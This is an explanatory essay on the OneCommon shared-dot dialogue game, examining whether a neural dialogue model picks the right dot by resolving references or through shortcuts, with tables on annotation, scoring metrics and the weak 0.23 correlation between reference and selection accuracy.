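# Right answer for the wrong reason: testing whether a dialogue model succeeds by tracking what is being talked about

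## The shared-dot game and what following a reference involves

A dialogue model is a program that interprets a conversation or takes part in one. Researchers usually judge such a model by its end task, which is the goal of the conversation, such as picking out an object that both speakers can see. A model can succeed at the end task and still be wrong about which objects the speakers referred to during the conversation. A simple test is to score the references and the result in each dialogue and check whether the two scores are correlated. Udagawa and Aizawa (2019), in *An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding*, ran this test on a game about grey dots and found a correlation of only 0.23.

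People can win the same game while talking about different dots. In one dialogue that Udagawa and Aizawa print, two players see different but overlapping parts of a board and must choose one dot that both can see. One player reports "three smaller circles almost in a line". The other replies "I think I see it" and asks whether the left one is the largest, but has a different set of dots in mind. The two still choose the same dot, so the game counts as a success, and their final choice doesn't show that they misunderstood each other.

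### Common ground and reference

At that moment, the two players lacked common ground. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, uses the term for everything that a group of people know, believe, perceive or assume and also take each other to share. In his example, Ken and Maggy agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. For the meeting to be common ground, each must expect it, believe that the other expects it, and believe that they both believe this about each other. The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term to the study of language in use in his 1967 lectures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Ground in Pragmatics*.

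Speakers add to their common ground piece by piece. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding and split each contribution into two phases. A speaker presents an utterance, and the partner accepts it by giving evidence of having understood, such as a "yeah" or a reply that makes sense only if the message got through. The evidence can mislead, as "I think I see it" did. On Clark and Brennan's account, the pair moves on once both believe that the partner has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Two people who only need one dot in common have little reason to clear up every earlier description, so even a competent pair may leave some errors uncorrected.

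A referring expression is a phrase that picks out one or more objects, such as "the large black dot". The object or set of objects it picks out is its referent, and working out the referent is called reference resolution. *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (Fried, Chiu and Klein, 2021), which presents a later system for the dot game, treats "three gray dots" as having a single referent with three members. It also allows a referent to be empty when a description matches nothing in view.

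People talking face to face can do much of this by pointing. Clark and Brennan also describe verbal techniques, such as giving an instruction in instalments. An expert explaining how to assemble a pump tells a novice to pick up the spout, compares its shape to the tip of an oil can, and waits for an "okay" before saying where it goes. Players typing at separate screens can use only the verbal techniques.

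Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, measured how often people resolve a reference wrongly and believe they have it right. They used an older game, in which one player describes a route and the other draws it on a slightly different map. They had the language model GPT-5 record, for 13,077 expressions, which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener settled on. One author checked 504 of these records by hand and found 94.4% free of errors. The listener had settled on the wrong landmark in 1.82% of cases. For landmarks that appeared twice on the map of the player giving directions and once on the follower's, the figure was 12.0%. In one dialogue the giver meant the lower of two places called "vast meadow", but the follower's map showed only the upper one, so the follower assumed the giver meant that. The follower then described where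 it was, and the giver went along, so they ended up agreeing on a meadow the giver had not meant.

Some recent models have trouble distinguishing what both speakers can see from what they have agreed on. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) gave vision-language models, which take images as well as text, the same map dialogues and asked whether the two players meant the same landmark. With the text alone, Qwen3-VL-8B identified 67.7% of the cases in which they did not, or did not yet. Adding both maps improved its overall performance, but it identified only 51.8% of those cases. A written description of the maps had much the same effect, while blank images made the model more likely to answer that the players did not agree. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats a landmark's presence on both maps as evidence that the players have agreed on it. They tested only small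 open models, of up to 12 billion parameters, and the pattern was clearest in Qwen3-VL-8B.

### The OneCommon game

The dots come from OneCommon, a game that Udagawa and Aizawa (2019) presented in *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context*. Two players each see part of the same flat board through a circular window. The windows are the same size but in slightly different places. Each shows seven dots, and four, five or six of these appear in both windows, so the board holds eight to ten dots in total. Neither player knows which dots the other can see. They take turns typing messages, then each select one dot, with no second try. They win only if they select the same dot. In the version that Fried and colleagues describe, a player who has selected a dot can't send any more messages, and the partner learns that the player has chosen but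 not which dot. Two players choosing at random on a board with four shared dots would win about 8% of the time.

In a winning game that Udagawa prints, one player first describes three dots in a line, with the middle one the largest and darkest. The partner can't see them and instead describes a large medium-grey dot under a small, darker one. The first player asks whether the larger dot is slightly to the left. The partner answers, "Yes, slightly," and proposes choosing the larger dot, which both players then select.

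This takes so much checking partly because each player sees only part of the board. If both saw all of it, one of them could always finish the game by typing "select the darkest dot", as Udagawa points out. With separate views, the darkest dot in one may lie outside the other, and a partner who follows the instruction faithfully will choose a different dot. Chiu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue*, note that a player who sees only light dots may describe one of them as dark when the partner would not consider it dark. A description may also fit only partly. When told about five larger dots close together, one player answered, "i have three that could be part of that".

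The dots add to the difficulty because their size, shade and position vary continuously, so no line separates dark grey from black. Players use "black" for the darkest dot in their window even when it is grey. Udagawa and Aizawa later looked up the actual shades of the dots that players described with common colour words. The ranges for these words, including "black", were wide and overlapped.

Words for groups of dots are harder to interpret. Any three dots that are not in a line make a triangle, so a window of seven dots can hold 35 triangles, and a player who types "triangle" is counting on the partner to notice the one that looks most like a textbook triangle. Even a plain phrase can have two correct readings. Chiu and colleagues give the example of a big light dot next to a big dark one, which fits two pairs when the light dot has a big dark dot on either side.

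The players therefore hedge, using words like "slightly" and "somewhat" about nine times per hundred messages in OneCommon. These words are almost absent from MutualFriends, an earlier game in which partners compare private lists to find a friend they share. Every attribute in that game is a name or a category.

Udagawa recruited the players through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, gave each pair up to six minutes, and barred them from choosing in the first minute to discourage guessing. The corpus has 6,760 dialogues, 5,191 of them successful. Pairs won 66% of the games with four shared dots, 77% with five and 87% with six. Four years later, Chiu and colleagues had new pairs play 74 games with four shared dots. They won 67.6%, so the difficulty does not seem to be specific to the first group of players.

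### Marking what each phrase refers to

The original corpus records the players' messages and final choices, but not which dots they had in mind along the way. For the 2020 conference paper that reports the 0.23, Udagawa and Aizawa had people mark the referents. They chose only the 5,191 successful dialogues, expecting these to be of higher quality. Every misunderstanding in the annotation, including the one about the three circles, therefore comes from a game the players won.

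Trained annotators first marked the referring expressions, which Udagawa and Aizawa call markables. They included the words before each noun but not those after it, so "a large black dot with a smaller dark dot to the right" gives two separate expressions rather than one nested inside the other. This produced 40,172 expressions. Software filled in the referent for 5,831 of them, where it was obvious or followed from another phrase in the same message, as with many pronouns.

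The remaining 34,341 expressions went to workers on Mechanical Turk, who ticked the dots in the speaker's window that they thought the speaker meant. Each expression received at least three judgements, 103,894 in all. Workers flagged the expression as ambiguous in 4.65% of judgements and as impossible to identify in 0.77%.

Two workers who judged the same expression agreed on 96.26% of the individual dots and ticked exactly the same set 86.90% of the time. Most expressions leave out most of the dots, so some of the dot-by-dot agreement would arise by chance. Fleiss's multi-π, a statistic that corrects for this, comes to 88.66 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Workers agreed more often on small sets. When one worker ticked a single dot, another matched the choice exactly about 90% of the time, against 71% for a set of five. For the answer key, Udagawa and Aizawa used the majority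 judgment on each dot and dropped the expressions that most workers had found unidentifiable.

The key records what the speaker meant but has no separate entry for what the listener understood. Li and colleagues find this gap in most corpora of this kind, and they designed their map annotation to fill it. In OneCommon, we can see how a listener interpreted a reference only when the listener goes on to refer to the dots, as the player with the wrong three circles did.

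### Three evaluations and two reference scores

Udagawa and Aizawa evaluate their models in three ways. In target selection, the model receives a finished dialogue and one player's window and predicts which dot that player chose. The window contains seven dots, so random guessing succeeds one time in seven, and a guesser who knows that players prefer conspicuous dots does better. Two people who did this task on successful games averaged 90.79% accuracy. In reference resolution, the model receives the dialogue with an expression marked, along with the speaker's window, and predicts whether each of the seven dots is among those the expression refers to. In self-play, the model plays the whole game with a copy of itself, writing its own messages, and succeeds if both copies select the same dot.

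Chiu and colleagues point out an advantage of self-play: the partner is always exactly as skilled as the model. But self-play can also produce transcripts that look better than they are. In one transcript from Udagawa and Aizawa, one copy of the model describes a large black dot with a smaller dark dot to its right, and the other replies, "I see that. Let's pick the large black dot." The reply is coherent, but when Udagawa and Aizawa inspected the referents that the replying copy predicted for its own message, they found that it had assigned no dot to "the large black dot".

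The two ways to score reference resolution can give very different results. Suppose a speaker types "three small dots", the annotators' majority choice is dots 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts dots 1, 2 and 4.

| Dot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' majority | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Model | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Judgement | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |

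Object-level accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no judgements, here five out of seven, or 71%. Exact match gives credit only if the whole set is right, so this expression scores zero. For "the large black dot", which refers to one dot, a model that predicts no dots still gets six out of seven judgements right, or 86%, and again scores zero for exact match.

Most phrases in the corpus refer to a single dot. The average across the test dialogues is about 1.4 dots out of seven, so a program that always answered "no" would reach just under 80% object-level accuracy while getting fewer than 4% of the sets right. An object-level score in the mid-eighties is closer to that baseline than to the 96% agreement between annotators.

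## Scoring references and final choices in the same dialogue

### Why two averages are not enough

Suppose a model gets the end task right on 70 of 100 items and the subtask right on 60 of the same 100. It could have got both right on as many as 60 items, if every item with a correct subtask also had a correct end task, or on as few as 30, if all 40 items with a wrong subtask had a correct end task. So the totals show only that between 10 and 40 of the 70 end-task successes came without a correct subtask.

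| How the results overlap | Both right | Only end task right | Only subtask right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| As if unrelated | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| As little as possible | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

A paper that reports only average scores of 70% on the end task and 60% on the subtask doesn't show how often the model gets both right in the same dialogue. With the greatest possible overlap, the model never fails the end task after getting the subtask right, but with the least, more than half of its end-task successes come with a wrong subtask.

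If a share *a* of end tasks and a share *b* of subtasks are right, the share with both right lies between *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*. This range is narrow when both scores are very high. At 95% each, at most 5 of 100 items can have a correct end task but a wrong subtask. For moderate scores the range is wide, and the only way to narrow it is to record both results for each item and count the combinations.

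Averages also hide differences when researchers give a model the same test twice. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, imagines 100 items whose average score stays the same after a change in the test conditions. Every score may be unchanged, or 50 may have risen by 0.20 and 50 fallen by 0.20. He also reports an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average was under one percentage point, while the median change per item, ignoring direction, was nearly seven points.

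According to the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every benchmark run produces the item-level results needed for pairing, but researchers routinely discard them after computing the average. The team behind the paper has built OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million item-level responses from 444 models. *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI*, a 2023 article in *Science* that the Santa Fe Institute summarised, had already recommended publishing a model's result on every test instance. But item-level results permit the check in the table only if someone has also scored the subtask, and most benchmarks score only the final answer. In OneCommon, the annotated referents made the check possible.

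### The model

Udagawa and Aizawa built a small neural network with two encoders, one for the text and one for the dots. Each encoder turns its input into vectors, lists of numbers that the rest of the network can use.

The text encoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes the dialogue in order and updates a vector, called the hidden state, after each word. The dot encoder makes a vector for each of the seven dots in a player's window from the dot's size, shade and position. It also encodes how the dot compares with each of the other six, including the distance between them. It then adds up those six results and attaches the sum to the dot's own vector. A phrase like "the darker one" depends on such comparisons.

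An attention module takes a dot's vector and a hidden state from the text and produces a single score for how well they match. Three output heads use these scores for different purposes.

The target-selection head uses the hidden state from the end of the dialogue. It turns the seven scores *s*₁ to *s*₇ into probabilities that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

P(player chose dot *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₇)]

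The reference head works on one referring expression at a time. It averages the hidden states at the expression's first word, at its last word and at the end of the message, then converts each dot's score separately:

P(dot *i* belongs to the referent) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*s*ᵢ)]

Suppose the scores are 2 for one dot, 1 for a second and −1 for each of the other five. The softmax gives the first dot 62% and the second 23%, so the model selects the first. The reference formula gives those two dots 88% and 73%, and the rest 27% each. With a 50% cut-off, the predicted referent contains the first two dots. If every score were below zero, the softmax would still produce a choice, but the predicted referent would be empty.

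The model writes messages with its next-word head, which uses the scores to weight the dots' vectors, combines the result with the current hidden state, and predicts the next word.

The reference head's predictions never reach the target-selection head. As Fried and colleagues note, the 2020 model used reference resolution only to define an additional training loss, a penalty for errors that training tries to reduce. Learning to resolve references could therefore improve the final choice by changing the parts the heads share, but the model could choose without first resolving any references.

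### Ten runs and their results

Udagawa and Aizawa trained five versions with different combinations of heads. They ran the experiment ten times, each time with a new random seed and a new 80/10/10 split of the 5,191 dialogues into training, validation and test sets. Each test set had about 520 dialogues, containing roughly 4,000 referring expressions. For self-play, they generated 1,000 boards for each number of shared dots. The table gives the average percentages.

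| Heads trained | Target selection | Object-level accuracy | Exact match | Self-play, 4 shared | Self-play, 5 shared | Self-play, 6 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 67.79 | – | – | – | – | – |
| References | – | 85.75 | 33.91 | – | – | – |
| Selection, references | 69.01 | 85.47 | 32.88 | – | – | – |
| Selection, next word | 67.01 | – | – | 42.07 | 57.37 | 77.00 |
| All three | 69.09 | 85.86 | 33.66 | 45.78 | 61.95 | 80.01 |
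| People | 90.79 | 96.26 | 86.90 | 65.83 | 76.96 | 87.00 |

The joint model, with all three heads, selected the player's dot in 69.09% of cases, well above the 49.44% that the best model Udagawa tested in 2019 reached on successful dialogues. But it found the exact referent of only about one expression in three.

The human scores were not all measured in the same way. The target selection score comes from only 76 dialogues. The reference scores measure agreement between two crowd workers, whereas the model's predictions were compared with the majority judgement. A majority judgement is more consistent than a single worker's, so a person scored against it would probably do somewhat better than 86.90%, and the real gap between people and the model is probably a little wider than it appears in the table.

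Training on references slightly improved performance on the other tasks. Adding the reference head raised target selection by 1.22 points when the model had no next-word head, and by 2.08 points when it did. The standard deviation across runs was between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the smaller gain could be partly luck. The gains in self-play were 3 to 4.6 points, which are less likely to be chance. The model trained on references alone did about as well on them as the joint model, so learning to predict the final choice seems not to have helped the network learn what the phrases meant.

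These scores don't depend on one implementation. Fried and colleagues rebuilt the joint model with a few technical changes and got 69.3% on target selection, 86.4% object-level accuracy and 35.0% exact match.

### Where the references went wrong

Udagawa and Aizawa also broke down the joint model's reference scores by the number of dots in the annotated referent. The "always no" column below, which isn't in their paper, gives the object-level accuracy of a program that never includes a dot in the referent.

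| Dots in the referent | Expressions per test set | Object-level accuracy | Always "no" | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 95.91 | 100.00 | 83.53 |
| 1 | 2,783 | 89.34 | 85.71 | 36.86 |
| 2 | 588 | 78.14 | 71.43 | 20.59 |
| 3 | 283 | 70.64 | 57.14 | 13.63 |
| 4 | 81 | 69.12 | 42.86 | 10.16 |
| 5 | 33 | 73.57 | 28.57 | 17.56 |
| 6 | 43 | 78.69 | 14.29 | 13.18 |
| 7 | 22 | 74.60 | 0.00 | 50.38 |

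The model did best when the referent was empty or included every dot. Udagawa and Aizawa attribute this to wording, because a model can get the answer from phrases like "none of them" and "all of mine" without looking at the dots. The annotation supports this explanation, since trained annotators had marked roughly three quarters of the expressions with an empty referent as obviously empty before the crowd workers saw them.

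Exact match never rose much above 20% for groups of two to six dots. Udagawa and Aizawa conclude that the model could not precisely track several referents at once, because players describe groups in complicated ways.

Expressions that refer to a single dot matter more to the overall score, because they make up 70% of the total and the model got 63% of them wrong. Their object-level accuracy of 89.34% in the table means the model made about 0.75 wrong judgements per expression, or about 1.2 per failed expression. Choosing a different dot instead of the right one takes two wrong judgements, one for the missed dot and one for the wrongly included dot, so at most about 18% of the failures can be of this kind. In the rest, the model included either no dot or the right dot and one other.

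*A Linguistic Analysis of Visually Grounded Dialogues Based on Spatial Expressions* (Udagawa, Yamazaki and Aizawa, 2020), a follow-up from the same group, points to the same weakness. The researchers observed that the reference head often predicts the wrong number of dots because it decides on each one independently. They trained an extra module to predict only how many dots an expression refers to, which it got right 92% of the time, and then selected that many of the highest-scoring dots. Exact match rose from 33.15% to 54.94%, while object-level accuracy barely changed, from 85.71% to 86.03%. In many cases, then, the network had already given the right dots the highest scores, but the cut-off had excluded some of them or included wrong ones.

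Other problems remained after the count was fixed. Udagawa and colleagues checked whether the predicted dots fitted the direction words in the dialogue, such as whether a dot described as "left" of another really was to its left. The improved model's predictions fitted in 65.5% of cases, compared with 95.5% for the human annotation. When they removed the dots' positions from the input, the figure was still 64.1%, so the model was making almost no use of where the dots were. Removing shade had a much larger effect on comparisons such as "darker", where the figure fell from 74.8% to 49.2%.

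### Pairing the two scores

The tables so far contain only averages. Udagawa and Aizawa paired the joint model's scores to see whether it resolved references well and chose correctly in the same dialogues.

Each expression has its own reference score, but there is only one final choice per dialogue, and a dialogue has nearly eight expressions on average. Reference accuracy was therefore averaged within each dialogue. In a dialogue with eight expressions, the model makes 56 judgements, seven for each expression. If it gets 48 right, the dialogue's reference score is about 0.86. The selection score is 1 if the model picked the dot that the player chose and 0 otherwise.

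Udagawa and Aizawa then computed the correlation between these two numbers across dialogues. A value of 1 would mean that the two scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship. The average over the ten runs was 0.23, which they describe as "relatively weak". They say they verified that the model often selects the right target "based on the *wrong reason*", without tracking the referents correctly.

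They don't report how many dialogues fit that description. A count like those in the opening table would have needed a rule for when to call a dialogue's references correct, such as an exact match on every expression or only on those that mention the chosen dot. The correlation needs no such rule, but it doesn't show how many dialogues "often" refers to. Udagawa and Aizawa released their corpus and code, so other researchers can retrain the model and count these dialogues.

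The correlation also comes from a model that only observed conversations between people who had won their game. The model could not ask about an unclear phrase, and it never had to recover from a misunderstanding it had caused. The 0.23 therefore doesn't measure whether the model would win more games if it resolved references better.

### What the model's own messages referred to

In self-play the model does take part, but nobody has annotated what its messages refer to, so Udagawa and Aizawa used the model's own predictions. A separate program, trained on the corpus to find referring expressions, marked them in each message with 98.9% word-level accuracy. The reference head of the copy that wrote the message then predicted which dots in its window each expression referred to.

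Udagawa and Aizawa found the empty referent in the reply "Let's pick the large black dot" this way. The other copy's message did refer to two dots in its window, though somewhat unnaturally. They write that they often saw messages that the model could not interpret correctly "*even by itself*".

Fried and colleagues saw a similar problem when they had people play with their version of the model. The model's messages mostly followed one pattern, a dot of some size and colour with another dot somewhere beside it. They often didn't match what was in its window. Fried and colleagues suspect the network had too little training data to learn both which dots to mention and how to describe them.

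However, the empty referent is weaker evidence than it looks. The reference head leaves out any dot that scores below its cut-off, and the gain from the counting module shows that it often left out the right dot even when that dot had the highest score. The replying copy may have scored a suitable dot highest but still below the cut-off. Printing the seven scores beside the message would have shown whether this happened or whether the reply wasn't based on any particular dot.

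## How a model can choose correctly without tracking the referents

A model that picks the right dot after getting the references wrong may be using a shortcut, a regularity that gives correct answers on a benchmark without requiring the ability the benchmark is meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer tell the colours apart once the experimenters controlled for the smell.

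Geirhos and colleagues produced the same effect in a small neural network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because its pictures have the same arrangement as the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

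The 2020 dot model's test and training dialogues came from the same corpus, so a good test score can't rule out a shortcut.

### Luck, other strategies and partial tracking

A model can also be right by luck. Someone who picks one of the seven dots at random will match the player's choice in about 100 of 700 games, and a second round of guesses will match in a different 100 or so. A shortcut beats chance over many games, but in a single game it can be impossible to tell a shortcut from luck. Fried and colleagues show a game that their rebuilt version of the 2020 model won with a human partner. The model described a large black dot with a smaller, slightly lighter one to its left. The person described a large light grey dot with a medium one above it. The model replied, "yes, let's click the larger one", and both selected the same dot. The model may have found the pair the person meant or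 just been lucky.

Some unexpected methods are not shortcuts. Udagawa gave the same board to two pairs of players, who solved it in different ways. A pair can start from a group, such as three dots in a line, or from a single dark dot, and either approach requires the partner to find what the speaker describes. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

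Choosing the same dot again can be a sound strategy for players, but a model can predict that choice without following the conversation. In *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments*, Udagawa and Aizawa (2021) had people play up to five rounds in which the dots moved between choices. When the dot they had last agreed on was still in both windows, players often chose it again, and they won at least 95% of these rounds. A model that knew the previous choice predicted the next one in 96.6% of such cases, and in 95.7% without information about the dots' colours. When the old dot had left at least one window, the model's accuracy was 67.4% with colours and 50.5% without.

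Partial tracking, in which a model works out only some of the references, is enough when the skipped references don't affect the choice. Suppose a player describes a very dark dot as "darker" than its neighbour. A model can find the dark dot without working out which neighbour the player meant. Udagawa and colleagues looked for such cases in 600 OneCommon dialogues. Of 2,601 descriptions that related one dot or group to another, 1,805 (69%) would have held even if the second were ignored. For example, a dot described as left of another might lie in the left half of the window. A model that skips the second dot gets a lower reference score, but its choice still depends on what the speaker said.

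### Conspicuous dots

Players in OneCommon prefer some kinds of dots to others, and a model can use this pattern without reading the dialogue. Udagawa found that 62.7% of players' final choices fell on darker dots. Size mattered less, with 54.3% of choices on larger dots. Dots with extreme shades or sizes were the most popular. These preferences are reasonable, because people who want to coordinate tend to pick whatever is likely to stand out to both of them.

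To test how well the dots alone predict a player's choice, Udagawa trained models without the dialogue. The input was the horizontal position, vertical position, size and shade of each of the seven dots, 28 numbers in all. The network learned from the players' recorded choices to give a higher probability to dots like those people had picked. A second version also compared each pair of dots. Udagawa then trained both versions again with the dialogue added. The table shows how often each one predicted the player's choice.

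| What the model received | All games (%) | Successful games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 14.28 | 14.28 |
| Dots | 27.90 | 29.59 |
| Dots and comparisons | 31.94 | 32.40 |
| Dots and dialogue | 40.27 | 43.82 |
| Dots, comparisons and dialogue | 43.09 | 49.44 |
| People, with dots and dialogue | 82.50 | 90.79 |

Without any dialogue, the better model was right more than twice as often as chance. Adding the dialogue raised its accuracy by 11 points to 43.09%, a smaller gain than the 18 points by which it already beat chance. A reader who saw only the final figure might have thought the model understood language much better than it did.

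The 2020 model could have learned the same regularity and scored dark dots higher whatever the players said. But it must have used the dialogue to predict many of the choices, because it got 69.09% right, more than twice the 32.40% that the dialogue-free model reached on successful games.

The model could still have combined the words and the dots' appearance. It might use the words to narrow the choice to two or three dots, then pick the darkest. Udagawa and Aizawa don't report results for a version of the 2020 model trained without text, which would at least show how accurately its newer design could choose from the dots alone. Another test would compare the 2020 model's accuracy on games that ended with a conspicuous dot and games that ended with an ordinary one. Lower accuracy on ordinary dots would suggest that the model relies on conspicuousness but wouldn't prove it, since players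 may also find those dots harder to describe.

Conspicuousness is more useful in target selection than in the game itself, where the two players' windows differ.

### When the last message settles the choice

A model can also choose correctly from the last message alone if that message identifies the target. For example, the last message might be "let's pick the large black one" when there is only one large black dot in the window. If the dialogue has eight referring expressions, the model could get the first seven wrong and still choose the right dot.

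The design of the 2020 model makes this plausible. The model bases its choice on the hidden state at the end of the dialogue, not on the referents it predicted for earlier phrases, and the latest words may well influence that state the most.

A model that uses only the last message still partly tracks the referents if it correctly resolves a phrase like "the large black one". But if the last message is "let's choose the larger one", only the earlier messages establish which dots the speaker is comparing. A model that ignores those messages may rely on the last message and its preference for conspicuous dots to pick the largest dot in view. It will be right whenever the speaker meant that dot.

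For OneCommon, this explanation is still a hypothesis. Udagawa and Aizawa did not test their model on the last message alone, or on dialogues with the last message removed. There is some evidence that the last message often isn't enough. When Fried and colleagues gave their own model a memory of which dots the players had mentioned, its accuracy on the final choice rose from 70.9% to 83.3%. Earlier references therefore carry useful information that a model without that memory may fail to use.

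The closest test comes from GuessWhat?!, a game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to find out which object in a photograph the other has in mind. The last question is usually the most detailed, for example "Is it the scissor on the left of the picture?" Greco, Testoni and Bernardi (2020), in *Which Turn do Neural Models Exploit the Most to Solve GuessWhat?*, gave models finished human dialogues and asked them to pick the object. One model was an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to the GRU in the 2020 dot model. On dialogues with five questions, its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 46.8% when the researchers removed the last question and answer.

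They also reversed the order of the questions, which should make little difference to a person. The LSTM's accuracy over all games dropped from 64.7% to 56.0%, while the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, dropped only from 67.9% to 66.5%. The LSTM was sensitive to where information appeared in the dialogue, as the hypothesis about the dot model would predict.

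But removing the most informative question would make any player do worse, including a model that followed the whole conversation. The LSTM also did far better without that question than random guessing would, since a game has eight candidate objects on average. The last question clearly matters, but to find out whether it is sufficient, researchers would have to give the model only that question.

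The last answer also affects how hard the choice is. Testoni, Greco and Bernardi (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Models Do Not Ground Negation, Humans Do*, found that 16,366 of the 18,840 games in their test set (87%) ended in "yes". A final "yes" usually confirms a nearly complete description, whereas the guesser usually has to combine a final "no" with earlier answers to see what remains. People used questions answered "no" well, but the models struggled with them, and some barely used them.

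Conversation history can matter even less when each question gets its own score. Visual Dialog is a benchmark in which a model answers a series of questions about a picture. In *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue*, Kim, Tan and Bansal (2020) checked questions from it by hand and found that around 80% could be answered from the picture alone. Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020) likewise found in *History for Visual Dialog* that only a small part of the data required the history. A model can therefore do well on most of this benchmark without remembering what the speakers have discussed.

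Researchers could use OneCommon's annotations to test directly whether a model tracks the referents. They could give the model only the last message, or check separately whether making the correct final choice correlates with resolving references correctly in the last message and in earlier ones.

### Agents that agreed about noise

In all these games the messages came from people, whose words already had meanings. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied two neural networks, the Sender and the Receiver, that developed their own code. They played a game that Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. Both networks see the same two pictures of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The Sender knows which picture is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, which have no meaning at the start. The Receiver sees the pictures in random order and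 uses the symbol to pick one. If it picks the target, both networks receive a reward, and training makes the choices that led to the reward more likely.

In a second version, the Receiver sees different pictures of the same two kinds of object. The Sender might have to signal "beaver" to a Receiver looking at a different beaver. Lazaridou and colleagues had expected this to push the networks towards symbols for those kinds, because they could no longer rely on details of a shared picture.

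Both networks take as input 4,096 numbers that an image-recognition network computes from each picture. After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these with random numbers, so there were no objects left to communicate about. A Receiver guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on same pictures (%) | Tested on different pictures (%) | Tested on noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
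| Same pictures | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different pictures | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Both pairs of networks were better at communicating about noise than about different pictures of the same things.

A simple code could produce this result. Suppose both networks calculate the same weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers for each input. One symbol means that the target has the higher sum, and another means that it has the lower. Two inputs almost always have different sums, so the Receiver can identify the target whether the numbers come from a picture of a beaver or from a random number generator. The reward depends only on picking the target, so training doesn't favor a code that names the animal.

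Bouchacourt and Baroni found signs of a comparison like this. They showed the Sender 1,000 pairs of noise inputs twice, swapping which input was the target, and its preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. They also saw the same overall patterns with vocabularies as small as two symbols, too few to name the 463 kinds of object in the pictures.

They then calculated how similar each pair of pictures was in the Sender's internal representation, in the Receiver's and in the original input. In successful runs of the same-picture game, the Sender's and Receiver's similarities had come to match each other closely, with a correlation of 0.98, while moving away from those of the input, with a correlation of only 0.33. The Sender represented two similar pictures of avocados very differently, but a cabin in a field and a telephone almost alike.

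The networks can win on noise, where there are no objects to recognise, so winning is poor evidence that they recognise objects. Their code may still have carried information about objects, because a weighted sum that ranks two noise inputs can also tend to rank beavers above bayonets. The pair trained on different pictures won 83% of those games, so its code must often have given the same result for two pictures of the same kind of thing.

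Harder games can lead networks to send messages that convey more about objects. In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) used a game in which the receiver had to find the target among 128 pictures. They cropped, rotated and recoloured the two players' pictures independently, which made low-level details less reliable. The networks' messages then captured about as much information about the objects as they did when the researchers used an image-recognition network trained on labelled pictures.

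The OneCommon models learn to write from human messages, so they are less free to invent a code. But two copies of a model share its habits, such as a preference for dark dots or an odd use of "black", and these may help them agree with each other more than with a person. Udagawa and Aizawa warn of this in their work on moving dots, where their best model averaged 1.94 successful rounds with a copy of itself and 1.00 with people.

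## What a correlation of 0.23 means

In each dialogue, the joint model has a graded reference score, such as 86%, and a selection score of either 1 or 0. The usual way to correlate a graded score with a yes-or-no result is the point-biserial coefficient:

r = [(M₁ − M₀) / s] × √(pq)

M₁ is the average reference score in dialogues where the model chose the right dot, and M₀ is the average where it chose a wrong one. The standard deviation *s* measures how much the reference scores vary across all the dialogues. The share of dialogues with a right choice is *p*, and the share with a wrong choice is *q*, or 1 − *p*.

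Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2026) prove in *smartcor* that this formula gives the same answer as Pearson's coefficient when the result is coded as 1 or 0. Udagawa and Aizawa don't name the coefficient they used, but it was probably Pearson's, which is the most common measure of correlation and the default in most statistical software.

### From a correlation to a difference in scores

The joint model chose correctly in 69% of dialogues, so √(pq) is √(0.69 × 0.31), or 0.46. Dividing 0.23 by 0.46 gives 0.50. The model's reference scores were therefore half a standard deviation higher, on average, in the dialogues where it chose correctly than in those where it chose incorrectly.

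Udagawa and Aizawa don't report *s*, so we can't convert the gap into percentage points from their paper alone. If *s* were 8 points, the gap would be 4 points, for example 87% when the model chose correctly and 83% when it didn't. A typical dialogue involves about 54 yes-or-no judgements about dots, so a 4-point gap would be about two more correct judgements per dialogue.

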